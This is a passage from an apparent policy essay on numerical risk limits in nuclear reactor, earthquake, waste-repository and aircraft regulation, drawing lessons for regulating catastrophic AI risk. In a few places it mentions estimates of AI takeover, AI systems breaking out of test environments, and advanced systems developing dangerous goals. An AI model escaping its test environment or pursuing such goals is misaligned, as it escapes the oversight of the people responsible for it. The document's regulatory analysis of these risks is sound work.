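Swiss law also sets an objective of 1 in 100,000 for existing plants, which leaves a middle band like the British one, but only a factor of ten wide.

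A reactor with an estimated frequency of 5 in 100,000 would meet the Hungarian limit but be at fifty times the Dutch one. The numbers are not fully comparable because countries include different accidents. One French objective of 1 in a million leaves out hazards such as earthquakes and floods, while the French limit of 1 in 100,000 for new plants includes them. Countries also define a large release differently, some by an amount of radioactive cesium and others by a description, such as a release that would force people to move away for a long time.

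Even the meaning of "limit" is not always clear. Gordon and colleagues list French and Indian figures as limits, but elsewhere say that both countries use numerical criteria only as an indication. They also do not say whether each country compares its number with a mean, a median or a percentile, so two limits with the same number could differ in strictness.

### Calculated frequencies and the accident record

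US light-water reactors had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years of operation. Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, converts this into a mean frequency of 2.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the average from risk assessments of 61 US reactors was 0.47 in 10,000. The observed frequency is therefore more than five times the calculated one and exceeds the NRC's goal.

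One accident is weak evidence of an error in the calculations. At the calculated average, the chance of at least one accident in 3,839 reactor-years is

1 − exp(−0.000047 × 3,839) = 17%.

The 90% range estimated from the record is 0.14 to 7.8 in 10,000. The underlying distribution gives about a 32% chance that the true average was below 1 in 10,000, so the record can't show whether American reactors met the goal.

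The worldwide record contains more accidents, but researchers disagree about which ones to count. Siu and colleagues compare several estimates made after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which a tsunami led to core damage in three reactors. One analyst counted Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as three accidents and obtained 2 in 10,000. Another counted the three Fukushima reactors separately, added an accident at an early American reactor, and obtained 4 in 10,000. An estimate that included several more early accidents came to 8 in 10,000.

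The second analyst lists four accidents in about 15,400 reactor-years, if Fukushima counts as one. If every reactor had the average accident rate calculated for American reactors, the chance of four or more accidents would be about 0.7%. Either the world's past reactors were more dangerous than today's American ones, or the American estimates are too low.

Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, argues that past reactors differed from today's. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as "exchangeable", as if they had the same design and operated under the same rules. He asks the audience to imagine an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. The failure rate is one in five whether the first or the fifth mission failed, but an early failure followed by four successes would be more reassuring. Similarly, four assassinations in 211 years give US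 presidents a 1.9% yearly risk of being killed, but nobody would use that figure for a president today. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed operator training and strengthened the requirements for emergency cooling. After Fukushima, it required plants to prepare for natural disasters more severe than those in their design.

This is a good reason not to use the historical average as an estimate for a particular plant, but it does not show that the calculated average is right. If every serious accident leads to reforms that make earlier experience irrelevant, experience can never directly test the calculation. Future experience won't provide a strong test soon, either. If 100 reactors ran for another ten years without core damage, that would favor the calculated frequency over the historical one by a factor of only 1.24.

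The inputs to a risk assessment are easier to check. Pumps and valves fail often enough to provide statistics, and Siu and colleagues consider exchangeability approximately valid for such components. They report that NRC studies of component failures were generally consistent with the rates in earlier risk assessments. Early on, experts overestimated how often plants suffer disturbances that can start an accident. Component records can't reveal an accident sequence that nobody included in the model. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessments miss some sequences, and think analysts should re-examine their methods if the record differs greatly from the calculations.

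### When every plant already meets the target

Japanese utilities calculate core damage frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, so all of them would easily meet a target of 1 in 10,000. Zheng and colleagues fear that such a target would make the industry complacent. They blame the Fukushima disaster partly on a "safety myth", the belief that complying with the rules made a plant completely safe, and note that a chance to add tsunami protection arose in 2008 but the work was postponed.

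They don't want a much stricter national target either. They expect that utilities given a target of 1 in a million would adjust their assumptions, consciously or not, until the calculated risk met it. A risk assessment would then be less useful for finding weaknesses in a plant. Japan's regulator is poorly placed to catch this, because it comments on the utilities' calculations without rigorously verifying them.

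Some of the Japanese results look suspiciously low. The utilities' figures for particular hazards, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion per year. The plants have improved since 2011, but for the lowest of these figures, the chance of a mistake in the analysis is surely far larger than the calculated risk.

Zheng and colleagues would instead combine national limits on health risks with a separate target for each plant. A utility would have to set its target below its latest risk estimate, so a plant at 5 in 100,000 might aim for 1 in 100,000. Every ten years it would update the estimate, choose a new target and commit to physical improvements. The physical improvements are essential because the utility could otherwise reach its target by changing the model. Even so, a utility could start with a pessimistic estimate to make later reductions easier,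 and honestly reporting a newly discovered hazard would make its results worse.

The evidence that numerical goals encourage complacency is also indirect. The safety myth that Zheng and colleagues describe developed around engineering rules, before Japan had formally adopted numerical safety goals. Fukushima shows that regulators and companies can mistake compliance for safety, but not that a numerical target makes this mistake more likely.

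Zheng and colleagues cite recent American policy in support of letting operators choose their own targets. While drafting Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, NRC staff wanted to make the 1986 health objectives binding. Industry groups objected that this would be inflexible, and the Commission refused to write the objectives into the rule. It proposed that applicants define their own measures of a plant's total risk and show that the result is acceptable. According to Gordon and colleagues, by July 2026 the NRC had adopted a licensing approach that applies to any reactor technology and relies on measures of harm to the public instead of core damage.

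This flexibility is useful because core damage frequency makes little sense for some new designs, such as reactors with liquid fuel. But it also gives applicants an incentive to propose the measure that makes their design look safest, so NRC staff will have to judge the choice of measure as well as the calculation.

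## Earthquake hazard and nuclear waste rules when experts disagreed

In the 1980s, two groups of qualified analysts estimated the earthquake hazard at the same American reactors, and their mean results differed, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still had to regulate the reactors. Over the next twenty years, it changed how it collected expert opinion, which statistic it used to judge compliance, and the number in the rule. Two American standards for buried nuclear waste raised similar questions because they apply numerical limits thousands of years into the future.

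### Two studies of the same reactors

An earthquake hazard study estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given strength. For each kind of earthquake that could affect the site, the analyst multiplies its yearly frequency by the chance that it would exceed that strength at the site, and adds up the results:

yearly frequency of stronger shaking = sum over all earthquakes of frequency × chance of exceeding the given strength.

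The analyst therefore needs to know where earthquakes start, how often earthquakes of each size happen, and how shaking weakens with distance. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that analysts must rely on expert judgment for much of this, because the records contain too few of them.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, studied 69 reactor sites. It questioned experts individually, some about the sources of earthquakes and others about ground motion. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electric utilities' research organization, covered most of the same sites. It put earth scientists into teams to judge the sources and had its own analysts choose and weight the ground-motion models. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean hazard estimates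 differed significantly at most sites, while their medians were much closer.

A National Research Council review panel found that the studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher. The panel compared the curves for three widely separated sites. At two of them, Livermore's median was well above EPRI's, and its range from the 15th to the 85th percentile was much wider. The means were often even further apart, because an average of numbers that span several orders of magnitude depends mostly on the largest ones.

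Many of Livermore's largest estimates came from its fifth ground-motion expert, whose model had an especially strong effect at rock sites. This expert had adapted data from the western United States to the East. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991*, part of a US Department of Energy standard, records doubts about the model's assumptions and how well it fit eastern recordings. The working group advised against using the curves that this model dominated and thought Livermore's mean might be unrealistic.

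Livermore first attributed the gap between the studies to their inputs. The studies had used different minimum earthquake sizes and ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. The National Research Council's panel pointed out that this did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the problem to how the studies had questioned their experts. Once Livermore allowed for this, the mean hazard estimates agreed to within small factors. At Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, preliminary results from a new Livermore study lowered the estimated mean hazard by a factor of about eight for shaking of 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity).

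Much of the original disagreement therefore came from how the experts were interviewed rather than from their views about earthquakes. Surveys of AI researchers have a similar weakness, since two nearly equivalent questions about automation produced answers 56 years apart. A regulator should rule out this kind of error before deciding which assessors to believe.

### A limit on the median

One way to limit the fifth expert's influence was to use the median, which a single high estimate barely moves. In a study of Princeton's plasma physics laboratory, Savy, an analyst at Livermore, recommended using the median hazard for design. The NRC also used the median in Regulatory Guide 1.165, its 1997 guide to choosing the "safe shutdown earthquake", the shaking that a reactor's essential safety equipment must withstand.

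The guide set a reference probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. An applicant would design the plant for the level of shaking whose median estimated frequency equaled this number. According to *Issue 199*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the number came from the yearly probability of exceeding the design shaking at 29 existing sites in the central and eastern United States. The NRC therefore set the standard for new plants to match existing ones, and did not have to decide what earthquake risk the public should accept.

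Comparing plants with each other also made the rule less sensitive to errors that affected them all. If a hazard model overestimates the frequency of strong shaking by a factor of three everywhere, the estimates for the new plant and the 29 old ones are all three times too high, and their relative positions stay the same. But the reference probability has to come from the same kind of estimate as the new plant's hazard. If a later study tripled all the estimates and the NRC kept the old reference probability, new plants would have to meet a stricter standard than the plants they were supposed to match.

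The choice between the median and the mean affected how strong a plant had to be. At Princeton, Savy's median frequency was 1 in 2,500 per year for shaking above 0.13 g and 1 in 5,000 for shaking above 0.19 g. Suppose the mean is twice the median at every strength, which for a lognormal estimate implies an error factor of about 7. An engineer designing for a frequency of 1 in 2,500 would choose 0.13 g using the median and 0.19 g using the mean. The mean would require the building to withstand almost 50% stronger shaking, but it could be built under either choice.

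### How the committee organized expert judgment

In 1993, the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to reconcile the two studies. The committee decided that a procedure for future studies would be more useful. Its seven members (Budnitz and colleagues) concluded that many of the main pitfalls came from how analysts organized a study and used its experts. They considered these problems harder to avoid and harder for reviewers to notice than mistakes in the earth science.

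The committee wanted a study to represent the range of interpretations that the informed technical community could support, and how much credibility each one deserved. It did not expect experts to agree. The "informed" community is partly hypothetical, because its views are those that experts in the field would hold if they had all seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions.

To achieve this, the committee separated the roles an expert can play. A proponent argues for one hypothesis, as scientists often do in their own papers. An evaluator judges how credible each hypothesis is, including her own, and questions the proponents. A resource expert supplies detailed knowledge of a specific subject, such as the faults near a site. The same person can take different roles at different stages but must keep them separate. An integrator, either one person or a small team, is responsible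 for the final result and cannot simply blame the experts for it.

The amount of work depends on how important and controversial the issue is.

| Study level | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the literature and estimates the community's range of views |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator brings these experts together to debate |
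| 4 | A panel of evaluators judges the evidence, and a facilitator leads the discussion and combines their judgments |

At level 4, each evaluator first gives her own estimate and then describes what she thinks the informed community would say. The facilitator tries to make the discussion thorough enough that weighting the evaluators equally is reasonable. If one view remains an outlier, the facilitator can give it less weight. The study's sponsors preferred this to strict equal weighting, which can let a single outlier largely determine the result. The committee also recommended that independent reviewers follow a complex study while it is under way, because by the end it may be too late to correct the procedure.

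In the earlier panel of five AI assessors, the one who estimated 3% would defend her reasons as a proponent and then evaluate everyone's reasons, including her own. If she is right but fails to persuade the others, her estimate may get less weight than it would in a simple average.

The procedure can also produce a result when nobody changes their mind, which was almost the case in the 2023 project with AI skeptics and concerned experts. The groups' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. An integrator who considered them equally credible would report a mean of about 10%. If she gave the concerned view only 5% of the weight, the mean would be 1.1%. An earthquake integrator can defend such weights partly by comparing each model with recorded shaking, as the critics of the fifth expert did. An AI integrator has no recorded takeovers to compare the views with, and would first have to decide who belongs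 to the informed community.

Budnitz and colleagues would consider their procedure a success if separate groups using it got results that overlapped within their uncertainty ranges. This is a reasonable test of a scientific method, but it is not enough for applying a fixed limit, because two wide ranges can overlap while their means fall on opposite sides of the limit. Budnitz and colleagues also left the choice between mean and median to each study's sponsors.

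### The move to the mean

In 2007, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offered applicants an alternative in Regulatory Guide 1.208, *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion*. This approach starts with an acceptable rate of earthquake-caused failure for a structure or component, and works back to the shaking that engineers should design for. It uses mean values, as the NRC's reactor safety goals do.

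The calculation relies on the fact that a well-designed structure can usually survive more than its design shaking. For the most demanding category of nuclear facility, engineers assume that this margin makes failure about ten times rarer than the design shaking:

frequency of design shaking = 10 × target frequency of failure.

For a target failure frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, engineers therefore start with shaking that has a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. They then adjust the design for how quickly the hazard falls as the shaking gets stronger.

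Both guides use the figure 1 in 100,000, but the older one applies it to the median frequency of shaking and the newer one to the mean frequency of failure. Moving to the mean did not automatically make the rule stricter, because the frequency used to choose the shaking also changed. Suppose a certain strength of shaking has a median frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. If the error factor is 10, its mean frequency is 2.7 in 100,000, which is below the 1 in 10,000 that the newer guide uses to choose the shaking. Before any adjustment, the newer guide would therefore start from weaker shaking than the older one. Both guides would start from the same shaking at an error factor of about 34, and above that the newer guide would start from stronger shaking.

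Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor, two of whom are engineers at the construction company Bechtel, argue that a target based on the mean takes too little account of uncertainty and so gives a plant's owner less reason to investigate the site thoroughly. This resembles the earlier objection that a mean limit can discourage testing, and it is less convincing where a site survey could lower a high mean.

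### Whether later studies agreed

The difference between the Livermore and EPRI means shrank, but the estimates kept changing. A 1998 trial of the committee's procedure included the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the trial's results for the plant were about 1.6 times those in Livermore's 1993 update, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 194*. This was mainly because the trial included a separate earthquake zone in eastern Tennessee. A different ground-motion model had a smaller effect.

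A factor of 1.6 is small compared with the original disagreement, but it could easily move an estimate across a fixed limit. In 2010, the NRC concluded from updated hazard data that strong shaking might be more likely at some eastern and central plants than their designs had assumed. The next year it selected 27 reactors for priority earthquake reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NRC considered the operating plants safe while it investigated, partly because they had safety margins beyond the shaking they were designed for.

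EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC eventually spent four years building a shared model of earthquake sources, as reported in PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*. This model replaced the ones that industry and government had used since the late 1980s. After the Fukushima disaster, American plants reassessed their hazard with level 3 studies.

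When a utility and its regulator share a model, they are less likely to reach different verdicts because they started from rival studies. But if the model leaves out an earthquake zone, everyone who uses it will make the same mistake. A regulator of AI could also get more consistent estimates by giving every assessor the same model of how catastrophes happen, but it would lose disagreement as a sign that the estimates may be wrong.

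### Release limits at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds radioactive waste from the US nuclear weapons program in a deep layer of salt. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much may escape during the first 10,000 years after disposal. It sets a permitted quantity for each radioactive substance. Analysts divide each substance's release by its permitted quantity and add the fractions to get a single "normalized release".

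EPA's *Results of PA* (1998) gives two limits:

- The chance of a normalized release above 1 must be less than 1 in 10.
- The chance of a normalized release above 10 must be less than 1 in 1,000.

A release ten times as large must therefore be a hundred times less likely. Under a single limit on the average release, one enormous release could count the same as many small ones.

The calculation depends on many quantities that nobody knows exactly. For its application, the Department of Energy drew values for these quantities at random and ran its model with each set. Every run produced a curve giving the probability of exceeding each size of release. The Code of Federal Regulations says how many curves are enough. At each of the two limits, there must be at least a 95% chance that the highest curve lies above the 99th percentile of all the curves the model could produce. If the draws are independent,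 the chance that *n* curves all fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99ⁿ, so the requirement is

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives *n* ≥ 299.

The Department used three sets of 100 runs, according to EPA's *Compliance Assessment Statistics* (1998). The Department's sampling method spread the draws more evenly than independent sampling would, so the formula is only approximate here.

The applicant has to show all the curves, but the verdict depends on their mean. The regulations require at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean meets the two limits. This is easy to mistake for a requirement that 95% of the curves comply. Suppose 300 independent runs give an average probability of 4% for a normalized release above 1, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The standard error is 12 / √300, or 0.7 points, so the 95% upper bound on the mean is

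4% + 1.645 × 0.7% = 5.1%.

The repository passes this part of the test even if some of the curves give a probability of 50%.

More runs would bring the upper bound closer to 4% without anyone learning more about the salt. The requirement protects against a lucky sample but not against a flaw in the model, which would affect every run. An AI company could similarly run a catastrophe model a million times and estimate its mean very precisely, even if the model were so flawed that the mean was meaningless.

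EPA set a slightly different rule for radiation doses to individuals. It requires 95% confidence that both the mean and the median comply, so in effect the higher of the two has to meet the limit. The mean is usually higher, but not always, as in the earlier example of a system with two possible defects.

### Why EPA gave up the median at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain in Nevada was the planned repository for used fuel from American reactors. In 2001, EPA set a limit of 15 millirem per year on the dose a representative person living nearby could receive during the first 10,000 years. (Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The National Academy of Sciences had recommended judging the repository at the time of greatest risk, which might come hundreds of thousands of years later. By law, EPA's standard had to be consistent with the Academy's recommendations, so a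 federal court struck down the 10,000-year cutoff in 2004.

In 2005, EPA proposed extending the standard to a million years, with a limit of 350 millirem after the first 10,000 years. It would compare this higher limit with the median projected dose, while still using the mean for the earlier period. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) explains that a few very unlikely combinations of assumptions could produce extremely high doses and pull up the mean. EPA also worried that analysts would add pessimistic assumptions to make up for what they did not know. It thought the median would better represent most of the projections.

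The final rule of 2008 instead set a limit of 100 millirem after 10,000 years and applied both limits to the arithmetic mean. EPA gave mainly legal and practical reasons for changing the statistic. The Academy had recommended the mean, so using it clearly satisfied the law. The mean was also straightforward and matched the agency's practice at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. EPA did not claim that extreme projections were no longer a problem.

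Together, the two changes made the later limit much stricter. If the projected dose is lognormal with an error factor of 10, a mean of 100 millirem corresponds to a median of about 38 millirem. The proposal would have allowed a median of 350 millirem, about nine times as high. Lowering the number from 350 to 100 accounts for a factor of 3.5, and switching from the median to the mean accounts for a factor of 2.7.

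EPA's concern about pessimistic assumptions was reasonable, but the median was a poor remedy. If an analyst has exaggerated a corrosion rate to be safe, the obvious correction is to use a realistic one. Switching to the median would also hide real but unlikely failures that could expose people to large doses.

Before the analysts calculate a mean, they also have to decide which events to include. EPA let them ignore events with a probability below 1 in 100 million per year. Published estimates of the yearly chance that a volcano would disrupt the repository fell on both sides of this cutoff, ranging from 5.4 in 10 billion to 1 in a million. Over a million years, the lowest estimate implies a 0.05% chance of disruption and the highest 63%. An analyst who accepted the lowest estimate could leave volcanoes out of the dose calculation, which could affect whether the repository met the dose limit.

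The Department of Energy applied for a license for Yucca Mountain in June 2008, but the government stopped funding the project before the NRC reached a decision. The Yucca Mountain rule has therefore never been used to decide a license, whereas regulators approved the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant under its rule.

### What an AI regulator could not copy

Earthquake analysts can use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur. In many regions, each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer, so those of at least magnitude 7 are about a hundredth as frequent as those of at least magnitude 5. Analysts can't use this relation to determine how large an earthquake a particular fault can produce, which is one reason experts still disagree. But nobody has found even a rough equivalent linking minor AI incidents to an irreversible takeover. If AI systems often break out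 of test environments, that might be a sign of great danger, or it might lead companies to fix the problem while it is still harmless.

The geology of a site also changes slowly enough for a long analysis to remain useful. EPA ended its standard at a million years partly because it thought the site would stay stable enough for predictions until then. A nearby fault moves about 0.02 millimeters a year, or 20 centimeters in 10,000 years and 20 meters in a million. An AI system might stay stable only until its next training run. A four-year study like the one behind the shared earthquake model would be out of date long before it was finished, and a monthly cap would need twelve verdicts a year.

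EPA often told analysts what to assume when nobody could predict the future. Analysts must assume that the representative person near Yucca Mountain lives like today's residents of the nearby town of Amargosa Valley, and they may treat the climate after 10,000 years as constant. An AI regulator could also fix some assumptions, such as that the company carries out its current plans. It could not fix an assumption about whether an advanced system will develop dangerous goals, because that is a large part of the risk the regulator is trying to estimate.

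Earthquake regulators also had options besides permitting or prohibiting a plant. They could require a stronger building, or let existing plants keep running while they checked the safety margins. In 2011, an earthquake forced the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia to shut down temporarily. The shutdown drew attention to the earthquake safety rules while regulators could still improve them, an opportunity that an existential catastrophe would not leave.

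## The one-in-a-billion standard in aviation

Airliner manufacturers have to show that a system failure capable of killing many people should happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can test an aircraft long enough to confirm this rate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, therefore treats the number as one piece of evidence among several and can reject a design that meets the standard.

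### What the rule requires

Section 25.1309 of the US regulations requires each "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", and forbids any that could result from a single failure. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and people, and it is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually by destroying the airplane. The rule does not include the one-in-a-billion figure, but its latest revision, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), defines "extremely improbable" to mean that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operating life of all airplanes of that type.

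The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), under which an extremely improbable condition has an average probability "on the order of" one in a billion per flight-hour or less. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way to show that it complies. The FAA can also accept an estimate up to three times the figure, and sometimes more, as "on the order of" it. Two assessors' estimates of 0.3 and 3 in a billion can therefore both pass despite the tenfold difference, but estimates of 1 and 10 in a billion would probably lead to different verdicts.

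The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, describes one in a billion as an approximate value for "extremely improbable" in the European guidance. EASA had added criteria for hidden failures by January 2020, and manufacturers urged the FAA to match the European rules to avoid having to meet two sets of requirements. The FAA matched them in 2024, with a few exceptions.

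The verbal and numerical standards can conflict for a large fleet. Suppose 5,000 airplanes of one type each fly 100,000 hours. A failure condition with a rate of one in a billion per flight hour has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in those 500 million hours, so it is hard to say that nobody expects it. For 200 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, the chance is only 1.2%.

The figure applies to each failure condition separately, as an average over all flights. Engineers normally calculate the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. For a danger that exists only during part of the flight, this would make long flights look safer than they are. Suppose an automatic landing system has a 5 in a billion chance of failing catastrophically at each landing. On a ten-hour flight, dividing by ten would give 0.5 in a billion per hour, which meets the guideline.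 The FAA instead has engineers divide such a risk by one hour, regardless of flight length. The result is 5 in a billion, which exceeds even the factor-of-three allowance.

The 2024 rule does contain one numerical probability limit, for failures that nobody notices when they happen. Suppose that losing both of an aircraft's pumps would be catastrophic. If the backup pump is broken on 10% of flights without anyone knowing, and the main pump fails once in 100 million hours, the aircraft loses both once in a billion hours. But on one flight in ten, the failure of the main pump alone would be catastrophic. For a pair of failures like this, the rule now requires the probability of the hidden failure to be at most 1 in 1,000.

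This protects against a bad estimate for the main pump. If that pump failed once in 100,000 hours, the original design would have a catastrophe about once in a million hours. With a backup that is broken on at most 1 flight in 1,000, it would have one about once in 100 million hours. Inspectors can check the 1-in-1,000 figure by recording how often backups turn out to be broken, but they can't observe the one-in-a-billion figure directly. The FAA has put the 1-in-1,000 figure in the rule and left the one-in-a-billion figure in the guidance.

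### Where the figure came from

British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s while preparing to certify Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They reasoned that systems on the new aircraft should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight-hours.

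To check this total directly, engineers would have had to analyze every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

Later European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the assumption of about 100 conditions as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 conditions, each at the guideline, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the regulators intended. In practice many conditions should be well below the guideline, so the total could still be acceptable. But a manufacturer can show that each condition is below one in a billion without showing that the total is below one in 10 million.

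The division by 100 also depends on the type of aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas. If an air taxi had only 20 catastrophic failure conditions, that figure would limit its total systems risk to a fifth of what the British regulators allowed for an airliner.

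The FAA first published numerical probabilities of this kind in 1982. It now stresses that they are not accident-rate goals, although they were derived from an accident rate. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft certified with them have had an acceptable safety record. That record is good evidence for the whole approach, but it can't show how much the probability threshold contributed to safety, because the same aircraft also had to be able to survive any single failure.

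### Severity decides the number

Before estimating probabilities, engineers ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working or worked incorrectly. They assign each failure condition to a severity class, which determines how rare the condition has to be.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Guideline per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
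| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers do not have to calculate a probability for minor conditions, because ordinary industry practice is enough to satisfy the FAA.

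Each step in severity from minor to catastrophic makes the probability guideline 100 times stricter, so a disagreement about severity can matter more than a tenfold disagreement about probability. The FAA interprets "multiple deaths" as two or more. A condition expected to kill two passengers is therefore catastrophic, while a condition expected to kill only one can be hazardous. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, partly because the change would have broken with established practice and the European definition.

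### Why one failure is never acceptable

The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to make sure the failure is not catastrophic. In comments on the 2024 revision, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator objected to a related requirement for systems that affect the aircraft's structure. They wanted it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA disagreed, citing its long-standing position that no single failure can be accepted as extremely improbable, and warned that excluding such failures would reduce safety. Boeing supported including them.

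There is a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude they would not happen. The FAA does not let manufacturers use probability calculations to claim this exception, so a company can't avoid building a backup just because its estimate of the risk is very low.

The rule also makes the calculation depend on quantities that engineers can measure. If the failure of one part could cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer would need evidence that the part fails only once in a billion hours. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail during the same one-hour flight, each part needs a failure rate of only about 1 in 32,000 per hour, because the two rates multiply to one in a billion. Airlines fly enough hours to measure rates like that.

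But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If 1% of each part's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the rate of double failures rises to about 300 in a billion. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows that they are independent. Engineers look for equipment installed too close together, outside events such as a bird strike or burst tire that could damage several systems, and design or maintenance mistakes that could affect every copy of a part.

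Engineering judgment also limits the weight given to the calculated probability. For a simple system that closely resembles a proven one, an experienced engineer may judge a catastrophic failure extremely improbable without a calculation. For a complex or unfamiliar system, the FAA usually expects both a calculation and a qualitative argument. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough.

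The calculation leaves out some risks. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on mistakes by the flight crew. If the crew would recognize a failure and could deal with it without an excessive workload, the analysis can assume that they succeed. The FAA also exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirements, because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Leaving out a probability is sensible where it would be little more than a guess, but assuming that the crew will succeed treats their chance of failure as zero.

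### What replaces a probability for software

Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in a program will cause the same error whenever the same circumstances arise, including on a backup computer running the same program. Engineers can't test every possible state of a complex system, so the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The process is more demanding when a malfunction would have more severe consequences.

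Manufacturers commonly follow an industry standard called DO-178 for software. Its current version has five levels, from A, for software whose malfunction could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D, for minor effects, has 26. The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a requirement and having someone other than the code's author check it.

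The levels also differ in how thoroughly engineers have to test the code. Suppose a program should act only if two conditions are true. At level C, one test in which both are true may be enough, because it runs every line. Level B also requires a test in which the program decides not to act. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. For a decision with ten conditions, this method can need as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

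This evidence shows that the developer of level A software looked harder for mistakes, but not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The approach avoids an unsupported number, but regulators cannot directly tell how much safety each additional objective adds. A program can also meet every requirement and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong, so the FAA wants manufacturers to check that the requirements are complete and correct.

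### The Boeing 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, maintenance workers at Boston's Logan airport saw smoke coming from a battery on a parked Japan Airlines 787, and flames at its electrical connector. The airline had received the aircraft less than three weeks earlier. Later that month, a battery malfunction forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. During certification, Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight-hours, according to Air Cargo Next, a trade publication.

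AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* reports that the two events happened within the fleet's first 100,000 flight-hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of battery cells overheating in less than 250,000 hours. That rate is at least 120 times Boeing's estimate, far too large a gap to blame on bad luck. Even the lower end of a 90% range based on three events in 250,000 hours is about 33 times the estimate.

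The Japanese investigators thought Boeing's calculation was probably inappropriate because it relied on the failure records of similar lithium-ion batteries. They also found that the safety assessment did not account for the risk of heat spreading from one cell to the next. Boeing's tests had produced neither a fire nor any spread between cells, but both happened in Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Boston fire in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), the NTSB blamed Boeing's incorrect assumptions about the effects of a short circuit and too little guidance on how manufacturers should justify such assumptions.

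The method Ord and colleagues recommend for arguments that may be flawed would have given a more cautious estimate. Suppose a reviewer had given Boeing's analysis a 10% chance of being wrong and thought that, if it was wrong, batteries would emit smoke once in 100,000 hours. Her overall estimate would have been about 1.1 per million hours, 11 times Boeing's figure. That would still have been too low, but it would have given her a reason to ask for better containment before the aircraft entered service.

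The FAA grounded every 787 after the second event. It had not grounded an entire airliner model since 1979, according to Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner*. In April 2013, the FAA required changes to the batteries. The fleet's early experience had revealed the mistake before a battery destroyed an aircraft.

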